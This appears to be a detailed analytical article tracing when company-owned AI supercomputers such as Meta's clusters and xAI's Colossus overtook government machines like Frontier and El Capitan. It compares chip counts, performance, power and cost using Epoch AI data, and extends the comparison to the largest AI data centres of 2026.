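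One piece of evidence in Summit's favour is that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called it "the world's largest AI supercomputer" at its launch in June 2018, according to Wccftech. NVIDIA had sold chips for Summit, so Huang had a reason to promote it. But NVIDIA had also helped Meta design its 2017 cluster and was the main supplier of AI chips to nearly everyone else, so he was well placed to know of any larger machine that used NVIDIA chips. He would have known much less about machines that used Google's TPUs.

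Summit was therefore the largest AI supercomputer that anyone had disclosed in 2019, and probably the largest built from NVIDIA chips. Whether it was the largest of all depends on what Google had on its biggest campus. The dataset doesn't list a larger machine there, but that is weak evidence that none existed, because the dataset covers companies' early machines poorly.

### A machine for many sciences

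Summit's peak performance is also a poor measure of how much computing power any one AI project could get from it. The Energy Department wanted Summit for climate modeling, materials research, astrophysics and biology as well as machine learning. Pilz and colleagues caution that the leading systems of 2017 and 2018 mainly served scientific research and may not be directly comparable with those companies later built for large training runs.

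Summit's hardware was suited to very large training runs. Its network was "non-blocking", so all the servers could exchange data at full speed at the same time, as such runs require. But hardly anyone was training models on that scale. In July 2019 Meta's researchers published RoBERTa, a well-known language model, after training it for about a day on 1,024 V100s, less than 4 percent of the number in Summit. If Summit had used its chips as efficiently, the whole machine could have done the same work in under an hour.

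Meta's cluster worked much like a shared scientific computer. Meta reported running 35,000 training jobs a day on it. Even with all 22,000 chips busy around the clock, the average job would have received only about 15 chip-hours, or roughly two chips for a working day. So the division between public machines shared by many people and private machines that each trained one giant model did not yet exist in 2019.

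The computer that Microsoft built for OpenAI was closer to the later pattern, because a single AI developer had all of it. A university team that won 5 percent of Summit's time for a year, a generous award, would have had the equivalent of about 1,400 V100s running continuously. OpenAI had 10,000 GPUs to itself. If they were V100s, OpenAI had about seven times as much computing power as the university team, on a machine with little more than a third of Summit's peak.

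## Frontier, the GPT-4 machine and Meta's clusters: when the largest machine became a company's

Summit's successor at Oak Ridge, Frontier, started up in May 2022, and a company's machine had to beat it to become the largest in the world. Frontier has 9,408 servers with four AI chips each, or 37,632 chips in all. The chip is the MI250X from AMD, NVIDIA's main competitor, and it peaks at 383 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

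37,632 × 383 × 10^12 ≈ 1.44 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

That is about four times Summit's performance. Probably a few weeks earlier, Microsoft had started a machine in Iowa with about 25,000 A100s, which OpenAI is thought to have used to train its language model GPT-4. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so this machine had 7.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 54 percent of Frontier's performance. The A100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, while Frontier's MI250X is no faster, so at that precision Microsoft's machine reaches 1.56 × 10^19 operations per second and leads by 8 percent.

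The table shows Epoch AI's data on these two machines and some later ones. Performance is in units of 10^18 operations per second.

| Machine | Start date | Owner | AI chips | 16-bit | 8-bit | Power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 machine | 30 April 2022 | Microsoft and OpenAI | 25,000 A100s | 7.8 | 15.6 | 21 MW | $560 million |
| Oklahoma TPU pods | 12 May 2022 | Google | 32,768 TPU v4s | 9.0 | 9.0 | 12 MW | $300 million |
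| Frontier | 30 May 2022 | US Energy Department | 37,632 MI250Xs | 14.4 | 14.4 | 40 MW | $620 million |
| Tesla's H100 cluster | 28 August 2023 | Tesla | 10,000 H100s | 9.9 | 19.8 | 15 MW | $360 million |
| Eagle | 15 November 2023 | Microsoft | 14,400 H100s | 14.2 | 28.5 | 21 MW | $480 million |
| GenAI 2024a and 2024b (each) | 12 March 2024 | Meta | 24,576 H100s | 24.3 | 48.6 | 35 MW | $880 million |

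Frontier's power and cost figures are reported, and the rest are estimates. Epoch AI estimates cost by multiplying the price of the chips by 1.64 for the rest of each server, 1.23 for the network between servers, and 0.85 for a bulk discount, which comes to about 1.7 times the chip price overall. The same method puts Frontier at $970 million, more than either of Meta's clusters, so the reported cost in the table makes Frontier look cheap next to the company machines.

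### Why the 16-bit ranking is the better guide

AI developers rarely used 8-bit speed in 2022, so Pilz and colleagues warn that ranking machines by it would make those of the early 2020s look more powerful than they were in practice. They can't say exactly when 8-bit training became common, because developers seldom disclose which format they use.

The A100's design also made 8-bit training difficult. Its 8-bit mode handles only whole numbers, which suits running a finished model better than training one. Training involves many small corrections to the model, and these vary too widely in size to be recorded well as whole numbers from −128 to 127. NVIDIA added 8-bit numbers with a fractional part in the H100, and the earliest H100 cluster among the large machines in the dataset dates from March 2023.

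The best-known estimate of GPT-4's training, by SemiAnalysis, also assumes 16-bit speeds. It gives a total of about 2.15 × 10^25 operations, on about 25,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days at 32 to 36 percent of their peak. Using the 16-bit peak and the middle of each range,

7.8 × 10^18 × 0.34 × 95 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.2 × 10^25.

Using the 8-bit peak would double the total. The analysts' choice of the 16-bit peak shows which speed they thought relevant, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI trained in 16 bits.

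However, Frontier leads in only one of the three number formats commonly used for AI. At 32 bits, Microsoft's machine is again ahead in the dataset, with 3.9 × 10^18 operations per second to Frontier's 3.6 × 10^18. This comparison somewhat favors the A100, because NVIDIA's figure is for a mode that shortens each number to 19 bits before multiplying.

Frontier's advantage on a large training run was also probably smaller than its peak speed suggests, because AMD's software was less mature than NVIDIA's. But if Microsoft's machine ran at 34 percent of its peak, Frontier could train at the same speed by reaching only about 18 percent of its own, roughly half that rate.

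The choice of format therefore changes the date by years. If each machine is ranked by its speed in its fastest format, Frontier never ranked first. A company already had the lead in summer 2021 with China's Fire-Flyer 2. The GPT-4 machine held first place from spring 2022 until Tesla's cluster passed it in August 2023. At 16 bits, Frontier was still well ahead of Tesla's cluster.

### How outsiders know about the GPT-4 machine

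Frontier's chip count comes from Oak Ridge's own user guide. For the GPT-4 machine, outsiders have had to rely on press reports and inference:

- **Location:** Pilz and colleagues say that OpenAI "likely" trained GPT-4 in Iowa, citing a 2023 news report by O'Brien and Fingerhut. Epoch AI thinks the site was probably in Des Moines but calls this uncertain.
- **Chips:** The figure of 25,000 comes from the SemiAnalysis estimate.
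- **Date:** Epoch AI worked backwards from the training run. If it ended in August 2022 and lasted about three months, the machine must have been running by late May. The dataset gives 30 April.

Epoch AI rates the entry as "likely", one step below the "confirmed" it gives Frontier.

An error in the chip count could easily erase Microsoft's 8-bit lead over Frontier. Microsoft's machine would have been behind with fewer than about 23,100 A100s, and a round estimate like 25,000 could be off by that much. Frontier's 16-bit lead is much less sensitive to such an error, because Microsoft would have needed about 46,200 A100s to match it, nearly twice the estimate.

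### A possible company lead in spring 2022

Even at 16-bit precision, a company may have held first place just before Frontier started. China's OceanLight, the previous leader, had 5.95 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The GPT-4 machine passed it, as did Google's eight TPU pods in Oklahoma, which had 9.0 × 10^18 FLOP/s. According to the dates in the dataset, Microsoft led from 30 April and Google from 12 May, until Frontier took over on 30 May.

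Pilz and colleagues' table of leading machines leaves out this month because it lists only the leader each June. The lead is also short enough to be well within the error of the start dates, most of which come from public announcements. Oak Ridge must have had much of Frontier running before it announced the machine, so the companies may never have led. But Google had been installing these pods since 2021 and could have passed OceanLight long before May 2022.

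### Eagle falls just short and Meta passes Frontier

Frontier ranked first in 16-bit performance for more than 21 months, according to the dataset. In the second half of 2023, several company machines reached about 70 percent of its performance, including Tesla's and a cluster of 10,752 H100s belonging to NVIDIA and the cloud company CoreWeave. A private machine in China may have come closer in August 2022, with roughly 80 to 90 percent of Frontier's performance, judging by its rounded figures in the dataset.

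Microsoft's Eagle, announced in November 2023, came closest to Frontier, falling about 1 percent short with 14,400 H100s. Another 167 chips, or 21 standard eight-chip servers, would have put it ahead.

Epoch AI notes that Eagle was reportedly part of a larger system. It does not give the size or location of the rest, but even a small extension on the same campus would have made Microsoft's machine the largest in the world. The dataset counts only the 14,400 chips that Microsoft disclosed. This is a reasonable rule for compiling data, but it is weak evidence that Frontier was still ahead.

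Meta's announcement in March 2024 left no such doubt. The company described two clusters of 24,576 H100s, and each had about 69 percent more performance than Frontier. The dataset lists them in the United States but doesn't name a site. If they were on the same campus, they would count as one machine with more than three times Frontier's performance.

Each of Meta's clusters had about a third fewer chips than Frontier, but Meta passed it because an H100 is about 2.6 times as fast as an MI250X at 16 bits. Companies first passed Frontier with faster chips, although over the whole period from 2019 to 2025, company machines outgrew government ones because companies bought more chips. Frontier was almost two years old when Meta passed it, and the Energy Department had not yet replaced it with anything larger, at least by the dataset's figures.

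Meta also used a large part of this computing power for a single job, training the language model Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, on up to 16,384 H100s, presumably in one of these clusters. Those chips alone had about 12 percent more performance than all of Frontier. The clusters had probably been running for some time before Meta announced them, since it trained Llama 3 on at least one of them and released the model only five weeks after the announcement. Meta may therefore have passed Frontier in the winter of 2023–24.

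### Clusters that may have passed Frontier earlier

In July 2023 Amazon's cloud business began renting out H100s in clusters of "up to" 20,000 or more. 20,000 H100s would have outperformed Frontier by 37 percent, almost eight months before Meta's announcement. The single-campus rule keeps these clusters out of the ranking. According to Epoch AI's entry for them, there were probably several in the same availability zone, Amazon's term for one or more data centres run as a unit.

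To have passed Frontier, Amazon would have needed about 14,600 of the 20,000 chips already installed on one campus. "Up to" can describe the largest cluster a network is designed to support, and a cloud company can offer that size before it has installed all the chips. July 2023 is therefore the earliest date Amazon could have taken the lead with this offer, but not a likely one.

Oracle's case is similar, but Epoch AI handled it differently. In late 2023 Oracle said that its H100 clusters could grow to 16,384 chips, enough to beat Frontier by 12 percent. Epoch AI includes this cluster but dates its start to April 2024, because a report that xAI was renting about 16,000 of Oracle's H100s in May showed that a cluster of that size existed by then. If Oracle had already built the cluster when it advertised it, the company would have passed Frontier several months before Meta's announcement.

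Other offers and announcements are weaker evidence. Google said in 2023 that it could build clusters of up to 26,000 H100s for its largest customers, and the start-up Inflection AI announced a cluster of 22,000. Epoch AI lists both as planned because it could not establish that either company had built one. Lambda, a smaller cloud company, advertised up to 32,000 H100s or H200s in December 2023, but Epoch AI thinks they were probably not in a single cluster.

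#### Google's training runs

In November 2023, Google ran a training job on 50,944 of its TPU v5e chips. It's unclear whether they were all on one campus, so the dataset leaves this system out as well. Including it would not change the date of the crossover, because the chips' combined 16-bit peak was about 1.0 × 10^19 FLOP/s, only 70 percent of Frontier's. At 8 bits the system would have beaten Frontier, but companies already led in that format.

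The rule matters more for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a language model that Google trained on about 55,000 of its older TPU v4 chips, which together had 5 percent more performance than Frontier. Epoch AI believes Google used two groups of 28,672 chips, which would make the lead 9 percent, and dates both groups to August 2023. But the chips were in several data centres, and each group alone had just over half of Frontier's performance.

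By August 2023, Google had not overtaken the government under the campus rule, which suits a comparison of individual machines. The distance between Google's data centres matters much less to a government that wants to know who can train the most demanding model, because Google trained one model across them. By that measure, a company was ahead at least half a year before Meta's announcement.

#### The supply of H100s

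A company probably passed Frontier on a single campus by the end of 2023, though nobody has documented it. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that NVIDIA shipped about 500,000 H100s that year, and a campus needed 14,567, less than 3 percent of them, to beat Frontier. Microsoft had almost that many in Eagle alone, and the dataset covers only a fraction of the large buyers' chips.

### Whether companies kept the lead after March 2024

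The dataset appears to understate the 16-bit speed of Aurora, the Energy Department's machine at Argonne, so the US government may have retaken first place for a few months. Aurora has 63,744 Intel chips and a recorded start date of 13 May 2024. The dataset lists its speed as 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s at both 16 and 32 bits. That is about 52 trillion operations per second per chip, less than half the 16-bit speed of Summit's V100s.

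The figure seems to leave out the chip's matrix-multiplication circuits. Intel rates these at more than 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which would give Aurora over 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, twice the performance of one of Meta's clusters. By that rating, Aurora would have been the largest AI supercomputer until September 2024, when xAI started the first part of Colossus with 100,000 H100s.

Aurora's measured performance makes a weaker case for ranking it first. In 2024 it scored a little over 10^19 FLOP/s on the TOP500's test with lower-precision numbers. That is about three times the peak listed in the dataset, which confirms that the entry is too low, but only slightly more than Frontier scored on the same test. Aurora's theoretical peak is therefore an especially poor guide to its useful performance, though a ranking based strictly on peak performance would still have to put it first.

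### The range of dates

| Date | Company machine | Why one might choose this date |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2021 | Fire-Flyer 2 | Each machine counts at its fastest number format |
| Spring 2022 | GPT-4 machine, then Google's Oklahoma pods | First at 16 bits, but for a month at most before Frontier |
| July 2023 | Amazon's H100 clusters | About 14,600 of the advertised chips were already running on one site |
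| August 2023 | Google's TPUs for Gemini | Chips at several sites count together if they train one model |
| November 2023 | Eagle | The larger system had at least 167 more H100s on the same campus |
| March 2024 | Meta's two clusters | First disclosed machines to pass Frontier at 16 bits on one site |
| September 2024 | Colossus | Aurora counts at Intel's theoretical peak |

March 2024 is the best-documented date for a company's machine passing Frontier, but the change probably came a few months earlier, in late 2023, at a Microsoft, Amazon or Oracle site whose size the owner never fully disclosed. The 2021 and 2022 dates depend on a number format that developers hardly used for training or on a lead too short for the data to establish. Companies had probably gained a majority of total computing power years before the latest date in the table.

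## Colossus and El Capitan: how far companies had pulled ahead by early 2025

When Meta passed the government's Frontier supercomputer in March 2024, each of Meta's clusters had less than twice Frontier's performance. A year later, the largest company machine, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, had about 4.5 times the performance of El Capitan, the largest known public AI supercomputer. El Capitan, the US Energy Department's new machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, was itself much larger than Frontier.

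The table compares them using Epoch AI's data, except for the 64-bit row, which multiplies the chipmakers' ratings by the number of chips.

| | Colossus, February 2025 | El Capitan, November 2024 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s | 44,544 MI300As | 4.5 |
| 16-bit performance (FLOP/s) | 1.98 × 10^20 | 4.37 × 10^19 | 4.5 |
| 64-bit performance (FLOP/s) | 6.8 × 10^18 | 2.8 × 10^18 | 2.4 |
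| Power | 280 MW (estimated) | 35 MW (reported) | 8 |
| Power, same formula for both | 280 MW | 69 MW | 4 |
| Hardware cost | $7.1 billion (estimated) | $600 million (reported) | 12 |
| Hardware cost, same formula for both | $7.1 billion | $1.8 billion | 4 |

AMD's MI300A peaks at 981 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and NVIDIA's H100 at 989 trillion. The government's chips were therefore about as fast as xAI's, and Colossus led because it had 4.5 times as many. Both chips are twice as fast at 8 bits, so this comparison is the same in either format, unlike the one between Frontier and the GPT-4 machine.

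### How xAI built Colossus

xAI brought the first 100,000 H100s online at the start of September 2024. Musk wrote that the work had taken 122 days from start to finish, a claim Fortune (2024) quoted while noting that xAI had selected the Memphis site only in June. Counting back 122 days leads to early May, so Musk's figure must include some work from before the date Fortune gives for the choice of site. xAI saved time by using a former Electrolux appliance factory instead of putting up a new building. According to NVIDIA, as cited by the supercomputing specialist Lockwood, training began 19 days after the first rack of servers arrived.

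The second 100,000 chips were running by 17 February 2025, and Epoch AI mentions some evidence that they were already running in early December. The split between H100s and H200s comes from a post by Musk. The two chips have the same peak speed, though the H200 has larger and faster memory, so doubling the machine's peak speed took another 100,000 chips. Fortune, however, described the H200 as roughly twice as powerful as the H100 and reported that 50,000 of them would double the machine's computing power.

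Electricity was harder to get quickly. *AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Colossus used mobile generators because the local grid could not supply enough power. Lockwood instead concludes that nearly all the power came from a 1.1-gigawatt gas plant, because the site is near it. The first account is more convincing for the early months, since the lines to the site may not have had enough spare capacity even with a plant nearby. On either account, Colossus ran mainly on natural gas. Lockwood notes that the area had exceeded national air-quality limits for three years in a row.

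xAI ran gas turbines at the site before it had air permits for them, on the argument that temporary turbines did not need any. The Shelby County Health Department issued a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, ten months after training had begun. Local government did have some power over the largest AI supercomputer in the world, through its air-pollution rules, but it used that power after the machine was already running.

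### How the government built El Capitan

El Capitan is used mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for them, uses such simulations to check that aging or modified designs would still work. The machine has 11,136 servers with four MI300As each. Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025) describes a smaller related machine, Tuolumne, for unclassified work.

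The programs that the laboratory used to test El Capitan before accepting it show that AI played a small part in the design. *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) names 13. Eleven simulate things such as fluids, molecules and the Earth's climate, or solve equations that such simulations need. One analyses large amounts of data, and one trains a neural network.

El Capitan took far longer to buy and install than the 122 days it took to build Colossus. The Energy Department's laboratories asked for bids in early 2018. In July 2019, Livermore's contractor signed the construction contract with Cray, a supercomputer maker that Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) later took over. The servers arrived between March and May 2024. The laboratory accepted the machine in October and moved it to its classified network in March 2025.

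The comparison is somewhat unfair to the government, because xAI bought a chip that NVIDIA was already making in the hundreds of thousands, whereas Livermore ordered one that did not yet exist. According to Sandia News, AMD had almost no share of the data-centre GPU market in 2019, and nobody had run a production supercomputer on a chip that combined a GPU with a CPU, as the MI300A does. The laboratories also had to adapt their simulation programs to the new chip.

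Still, El Capitan's schedule strongly affected who came first. The original plan was for it to be fully working by September 2023 and in classified use by March 2024, according to *High-Performance Computing* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO). If it had started on that schedule with its final hardware, it would have had three times Frontier's performance, and neither of Meta's clusters alone would have passed it. The best-documented date for a company taking first place would then have been September 2024, when Colossus started.

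El Capitan may have held first place for a few months despite the delay. Epoch AI dates the machine to 18 November 2024, when the TOP500 ranked it, but HPE had finished installing the servers by the end of May. It then had 1.8 times the peak 16-bit performance of one of Meta's clusters, and it would have led until September unless a company had an undisclosed larger machine. Microsoft may well have had one, since Epoch AI thinks about 75,000 H100s were probably available to OpenAI in Goodyear, Arizona, by mid-2024. That estimate is based mostly on rumour and inference.

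By November any such lead was gone. On the day NNSA (2024) announced El Capitan as the world's most powerful supercomputer, it ranked fifth among AI supercomputers in Epoch AI's data, behind Colossus, the Goodyear site, a Meta cluster of about 100,000 H100s and Tesla's 50,000 H100s in Texas. Three weeks earlier, NVIDIA (2024) had called Colossus the world's largest AI supercomputer. NNSA based its claim on the TOP500's 64-bit test, on which El Capitan had the highest score on record. xAI had not entered Colossus in the TOP500.

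### What El Capitan does better

A weapon simulation divides the weapon into millions or billions of small zones and calculates how the material in each one moves, heats up and pushes on its neighbours. Rounding errors can build up over many steps, so the laboratories need 64-bit numbers for much of this work. NVIDIA rates the H100 at 34 trillion 64-bit operations per second for general arithmetic and 67 trillion for matrix multiplication. The MI300A is about 1.8 times as fast in both cases.

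This reduces Colossus's lead, but with 4.5 times as many chips, Colossus still has about 2.4 times El Capitan's 64-bit peak. El Capitan reached 1.742 × 10^18 operations per second on the TOP500's test, and Colossus could match that by running at only about a quarter of its general 64-bit peak. El Capitan was the fastest machine measured on 64-bit work, but it probably didn't have the most raw 64-bit speed.

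El Capitan's main advantages for simulation are hard to express in FLOP/s. In most AI clusters, the ordinary processors and the GPUs have separate memories, and programs lose time copying data between them. In El Capitan's MI300A chips, the two share the same 128 gigabytes. The laboratories also have decades of experience writing simulation software for machines of this kind. Their program Ares ran four times as fast on 2,048 of El Capitan's servers as on 4,096 of its predecessor Sierra's. NNSA had estimated that a full, detailed simulation of a weapon, which took 259 days on Sierra, would take 16 to 32 days on El Capitan.

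El Capitan also seems to use much less electricity than Colossus for the same peak performance. Reported figures put El Capitan at about 0.8 kilowatts per chip, against an estimated 1.4 for Colossus. Epoch AI's formula gives 69 megawatts for El Capitan, but the reported 35 megawatts is a better guide. The formula doubles the power of the AI chips to account for the rest of the server, which overstates El Capitan's needs because its MI300A chips already include the main processor. For Colossus's first 100,000 chips, the formula came within 5 percent of the reported figure.

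### Why xAI paid 12 times as much for 4.5 times the performance

El Capitan cost about $13,500 per chip and Colossus about $35,500, including each chip's share of the servers and network. On these figures, xAI paid 2.6 times as much per chip for almost the same 16-bit speed.

But El Capitan's $600 million is what the government budgeted, while Colossus's $7.1 billion is an estimate based on typical chip prices. Estimating El Capitan's price the same way gives $1.8 billion, three times its reported cost, and cuts the ratio from 12 to about 4. Even $1.8 billion is probably too high, because the method adds 64 percent to the price of the chips to cover the rest of the server. Without that addition, the estimate would be about $1.1 billion and the ratio 6.5. At ordinary prices, then, Colossus's hardware was worth perhaps 4 to 6.5 times as much as El Capitan's, which is reasonably close to the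 ratio in performance.

Discounts for the national laboratories explain much of the remaining 2.6-fold difference. Pilz and colleagues cite The Next Platform's view that companies have historically paid 1.5 to 2 times as much for chips as the laboratories have. Dividing 2.6 by these figures leaves an unexplained factor of 1.3 to 1.7, which is well within the error of the estimate for Colossus.

The estimate of Colossus's cost could be off by a factor of three in either direction, which gives a range of about $2.4 billion to $21 billion. At El Capitan's price per chip, Colossus would have cost $2.7 billion, just inside that range. But an H100 would then have cost xAI only about $8,000, instead of the roughly $21,000 implied by the estimate. NVIDIA had little reason to sell at that price when customers were competing for its chips, so xAI almost certainly paid more per chip than the government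 did.

El Capitan's contract helped keep its price low. In 2019, before the AI boom, the government set a ceiling of $523 million for construction and left some design decisions open. A year later it changed the contract to get much more performance at no extra cost, according to GAO. The contract called for a 64-bit peak of at least 1.5 × 10^18 operations per second, and the finished machine has a peak of 2.79 × 10^18. AMD, as a newcomer, may also have accepted a low price to win a prominent customer.

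The $600 million does not include some public spending that made the machine possible. Upgrading the laboratory's power and cooling cost $100 million, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *NNSA Administrator Hruby dedicates LLNL's new Emergency Operations Center*. The department's wider programme to develop this generation of supercomputers and their software cost about $4 billion, though that also served Frontier and Aurora. The estimate for Colossus also excludes its building and power supply.

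Mixing reported and estimated prices also affects the long-term trend. Pilz and colleagues find that the hardware cost of the leading machines grew by a factor of 1.9 each year. At that rate, Summit's $200 million in January 2019 would grow to about $10 billion by February 2025, not far above the estimate for Colossus. But Summit's price included a government discount. If Summit is instead priced at the formula's $600 million, the annual growth factor from Summit to Colossus would be only about 1.5. The published rate is based on 57 machines, not just these two, but it is still likely to be somewhat too high because reported prices come mainly from public machines, which were more common among the leaders in the early years.

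### Why companies could spend so much more

The difference in spending arose after spring 2022, when Microsoft's GPT-4 machine cost an estimated $560 million and Frontier a reported $620 million. Two and a half years later, El Capitan cost about as much as Frontier had, while the leading company machine cost almost 13 times as much as Microsoft's.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two dates. This timing fits the investment cycle Pilz and colleagues describe, in which better models bring in the money for larger machines. By 2025, Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in a single year and Amazon more than $100 billion, so even Colossus would have taken up less than a tenth of either budget.

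xAI shows that the cycle can run on expected revenue. It was just over a year old when Colossus started and had sold little, but it had announced a $6 billion funding round in May 2024. Investors paid for the machine in the hope that the models would earn the money back. Spending of this kind can grow much faster than sales, and it could also stop quickly if investors lost confidence.

Companies also had uses for a large machine beyond a single training run. Pilz and colleagues find that between 2019 and 2025 the largest company machines consistently had about ten times the performance the largest training runs needed. Companies could use the rest for experiments, other models or answering users' requests. This helps explain why the largest companies build so many machines. In autumn 2024, Microsoft and Meta each started a site of about 100,000 H100s within two months of xAI.

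NNSA, by contrast, had bought 13 major supercomputers between 1996 and 2021, with two more on order, including El Capitan. Better weapon simulations brought in no money for the next computer, so each computer had to compete for funds with the rest of the nuclear weapons programme, where spending on computing had been falling for years.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory struggled to fund El Capitan. *Reflections on HPC at LLNL*, the laboratory's history of its own computing, recounts that a planning budget set aside $250 million for a machine that would cost about $600 million, and that the five-year budget that followed effectively ruled it out. In March 2018 the energy secretary, Rick Perry, visited the laboratory, learned of the problem and asked for a budget that would make the machine possible. The laboratory requested about $500 million in additional funds over five years and received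 part of it. It thinks it would very likely have ended up with a smaller machine if Perry had not asked. It paid in instalments through a lease, and delays to the chips helped by spreading the cost over more years.

GAO's report suggests that the government did need a machine as large as Colossus, at least for weapons work. NNSA told the auditors that its designers sometimes accepted less detailed simulations because they lacked computing time, and it expected El Capitan to reduce this shortage but not end it. The agency wanted more computing power than it could pay for, and its $600 million request was already more than the combined cost of its three previous systems.

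Slow procurement also contributed, since El Capitan missed its 2023 date, but it can't explain a gap of this size. Finishing on time would have given the government a longer lead over companies, but El Capitan would have had the same number of chips. Matching Colossus at El Capitan's low price per chip would have cost about $2.7 billion, almost twice the $1.4 billion that NNSA contributed to the department's whole programme for this generation of supercomputers.

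## The largest company sites in 2026

At the end of November 2026, the largest company site had about 33 times the performance of El Capitan, compared with 4.5 times for the first Colossus in February 2025. El Capitan was still the largest known public machine when Pilz and colleagues compared the two sectors in May 2025. A larger one may have started running since, but it would need more than seven times El Capitan's performance to bring the ratio back to 4.5.

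The largest site is Colossus 2, also in Memphis. It belongs to SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI within Musk's SpaceX. The table shows the five largest AI data centres by computing power, using estimates from Epoch AI.

| Site | Chip owner | User | AI chips | H100-equivalents (8-bit) | Power for computing | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | about 580,000 NVIDIA B200s and B300s | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | $47 billion |
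| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | about 400,000 B200s and B300s | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | $31 billion |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | over 1 million Trainium2s | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | $39 billion |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | about 300,000 B300s | 770,000 | 676 MW | $26 billion |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | probably OpenAI and Microsoft | about 300,000 B200s | 769,000 | 636 MW | $24 billion |

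El Capitan comes to about 44,000 H100-equivalents on this scale. The chip counts are approximate because most come from dividing a site's estimated performance by the speed of one chip.

The ranking depends on whether sites are compared by electrical power or computing power. New Carlisle needs more electrical power than Abilene but has less computing power, because Amazon's Trainium2 chip delivers about a third less computing per megawatt than the NVIDIA chips at Abilene. On 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still ranked New Carlisle first and listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW.

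These are data centres in Epoch AI's wide sense, groups of nearby buildings that may or may not share a network. Meta's Prometheus, for example, consists of tents, rented halls and ordinary data centres along the length of a business park. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), however, Microsoft has linked its Atlanta site to one in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away, with a network that carries only AI traffic. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* puts the Wisconsin site at 446,000 H100-equivalents. Together the two sites have about 1.2 million, more than Abilene has and more than Colossus 2 had in the summer.

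The cost column adds almost no information because it is calculated from the power column. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that each site's cost is its computing power supply multiplied by $38 million per megawatt, of which $26 million pays for servers and networks and $12 million for construction, land and utilities. The Colossus 2 figure in the table applies the same rate to its latest size. Actual costs can differ a lot. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing shows its AI infrastructure* reports that a draft of SpaceX's stock-market filing gave a cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two clusters at Colossus 2. SpaceX removed the figure before publication. It is too low to include the chips, but it would make construction less than a quarter as expensive as Epoch AI assumes.

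Amazon's announced cost for New Carlisle, $11 billion according to DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025), is also much lower than the estimate. It probably leaves out the chips too, since construction alone would cost about $12 billion at Epoch AI's rate.

### The forecast for June 2026

Pilz and colleagues extended their trends to June 2026 to predict the size of the leading AI supercomputer. Colossus 2 is a good test of that prediction because SpaceX's filing gives chip counts for each phase. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* quotes the filing's counts of 110,000 chips in the first cluster, 110,000 in the second and at least 220,000 in an expansion that Epoch AI thinks was running by mid-June.

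| | Forecast for June 2026 | Colossus 2 in June 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit performance (FLOP/s) | 5 × 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 2.2 |
| AI chips | 300,000 | 440,000 | 1.5 |
| Power, including cooling | 600 MW | about 1,300 MW | 2.2 |
| Hardware cost | $14 billion | about $25 billion | 1.8 |

The last two rows adjust Epoch AI's figures to make them comparable with the forecast. The 946 MW figure covers only the computing equipment, so the table adds 40 percent for cooling and other overheads, which is Epoch AI's usual allowance for a site of this kind. The hardware cost excludes construction.

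The forecast was too low because SpaceXAI bought about 1.5 times as many chips as predicted and because each chip was about 1.5 times as fast as predicted. The shortfall equals nine or ten months of growth at the rate Pilz and colleagues measured for companies' leading machines.

Like Colossus 2, the Atlanta and New Carlisle sites exceeded 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s in June by Epoch AI's current estimates, and Abilene had just reached that level. The forecast is much closer, however, if only chips that work as one machine count. The expansion of 220,000 chips has about 5.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s on its own, almost exactly what Pilz and colleagues predicted, but their campus rule would count all 440,000 chips.

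A chart published by Epoch AI in June 2026 shows that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since the summer of 2024. Pilz and colleagues found a slightly longer doubling time of eight months for companies between 2019 and 2025.

### How outsiders measure a site

Outsiders can estimate the size of these sites because the chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment usually has to stand outside the buildings. Epoch AI buys satellite images, identifies the type of cooling unit, and counts the units and their fans. Specifications for hundreds of commercial products show how much heat a unit of that kind can remove. Then

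power for computing = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ overhead,

where the overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting.

At a Google building in Omaha, for instance, an image showed seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these, the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

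Diesel generators and gas turbines pollute the air, so their owners normally need air permits. The applications may include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. Epoch AI uses these applications along with building permits, tax agreements and companies' statements to investors.

If the company has disclosed the number of chips, it is more reliable to multiply that number by the server power per chip and add 14 percent for other computing equipment. SpaceX's filing gives 210 MW for the first cluster at Colossus 2, or 239 MW with the 14 percent added. The same method gives the 946 MW above for all three phases. The cooling equipment in the images could support about 850 MW and the power supply about 900 MW, so the three estimates agree to within about 10 percent.

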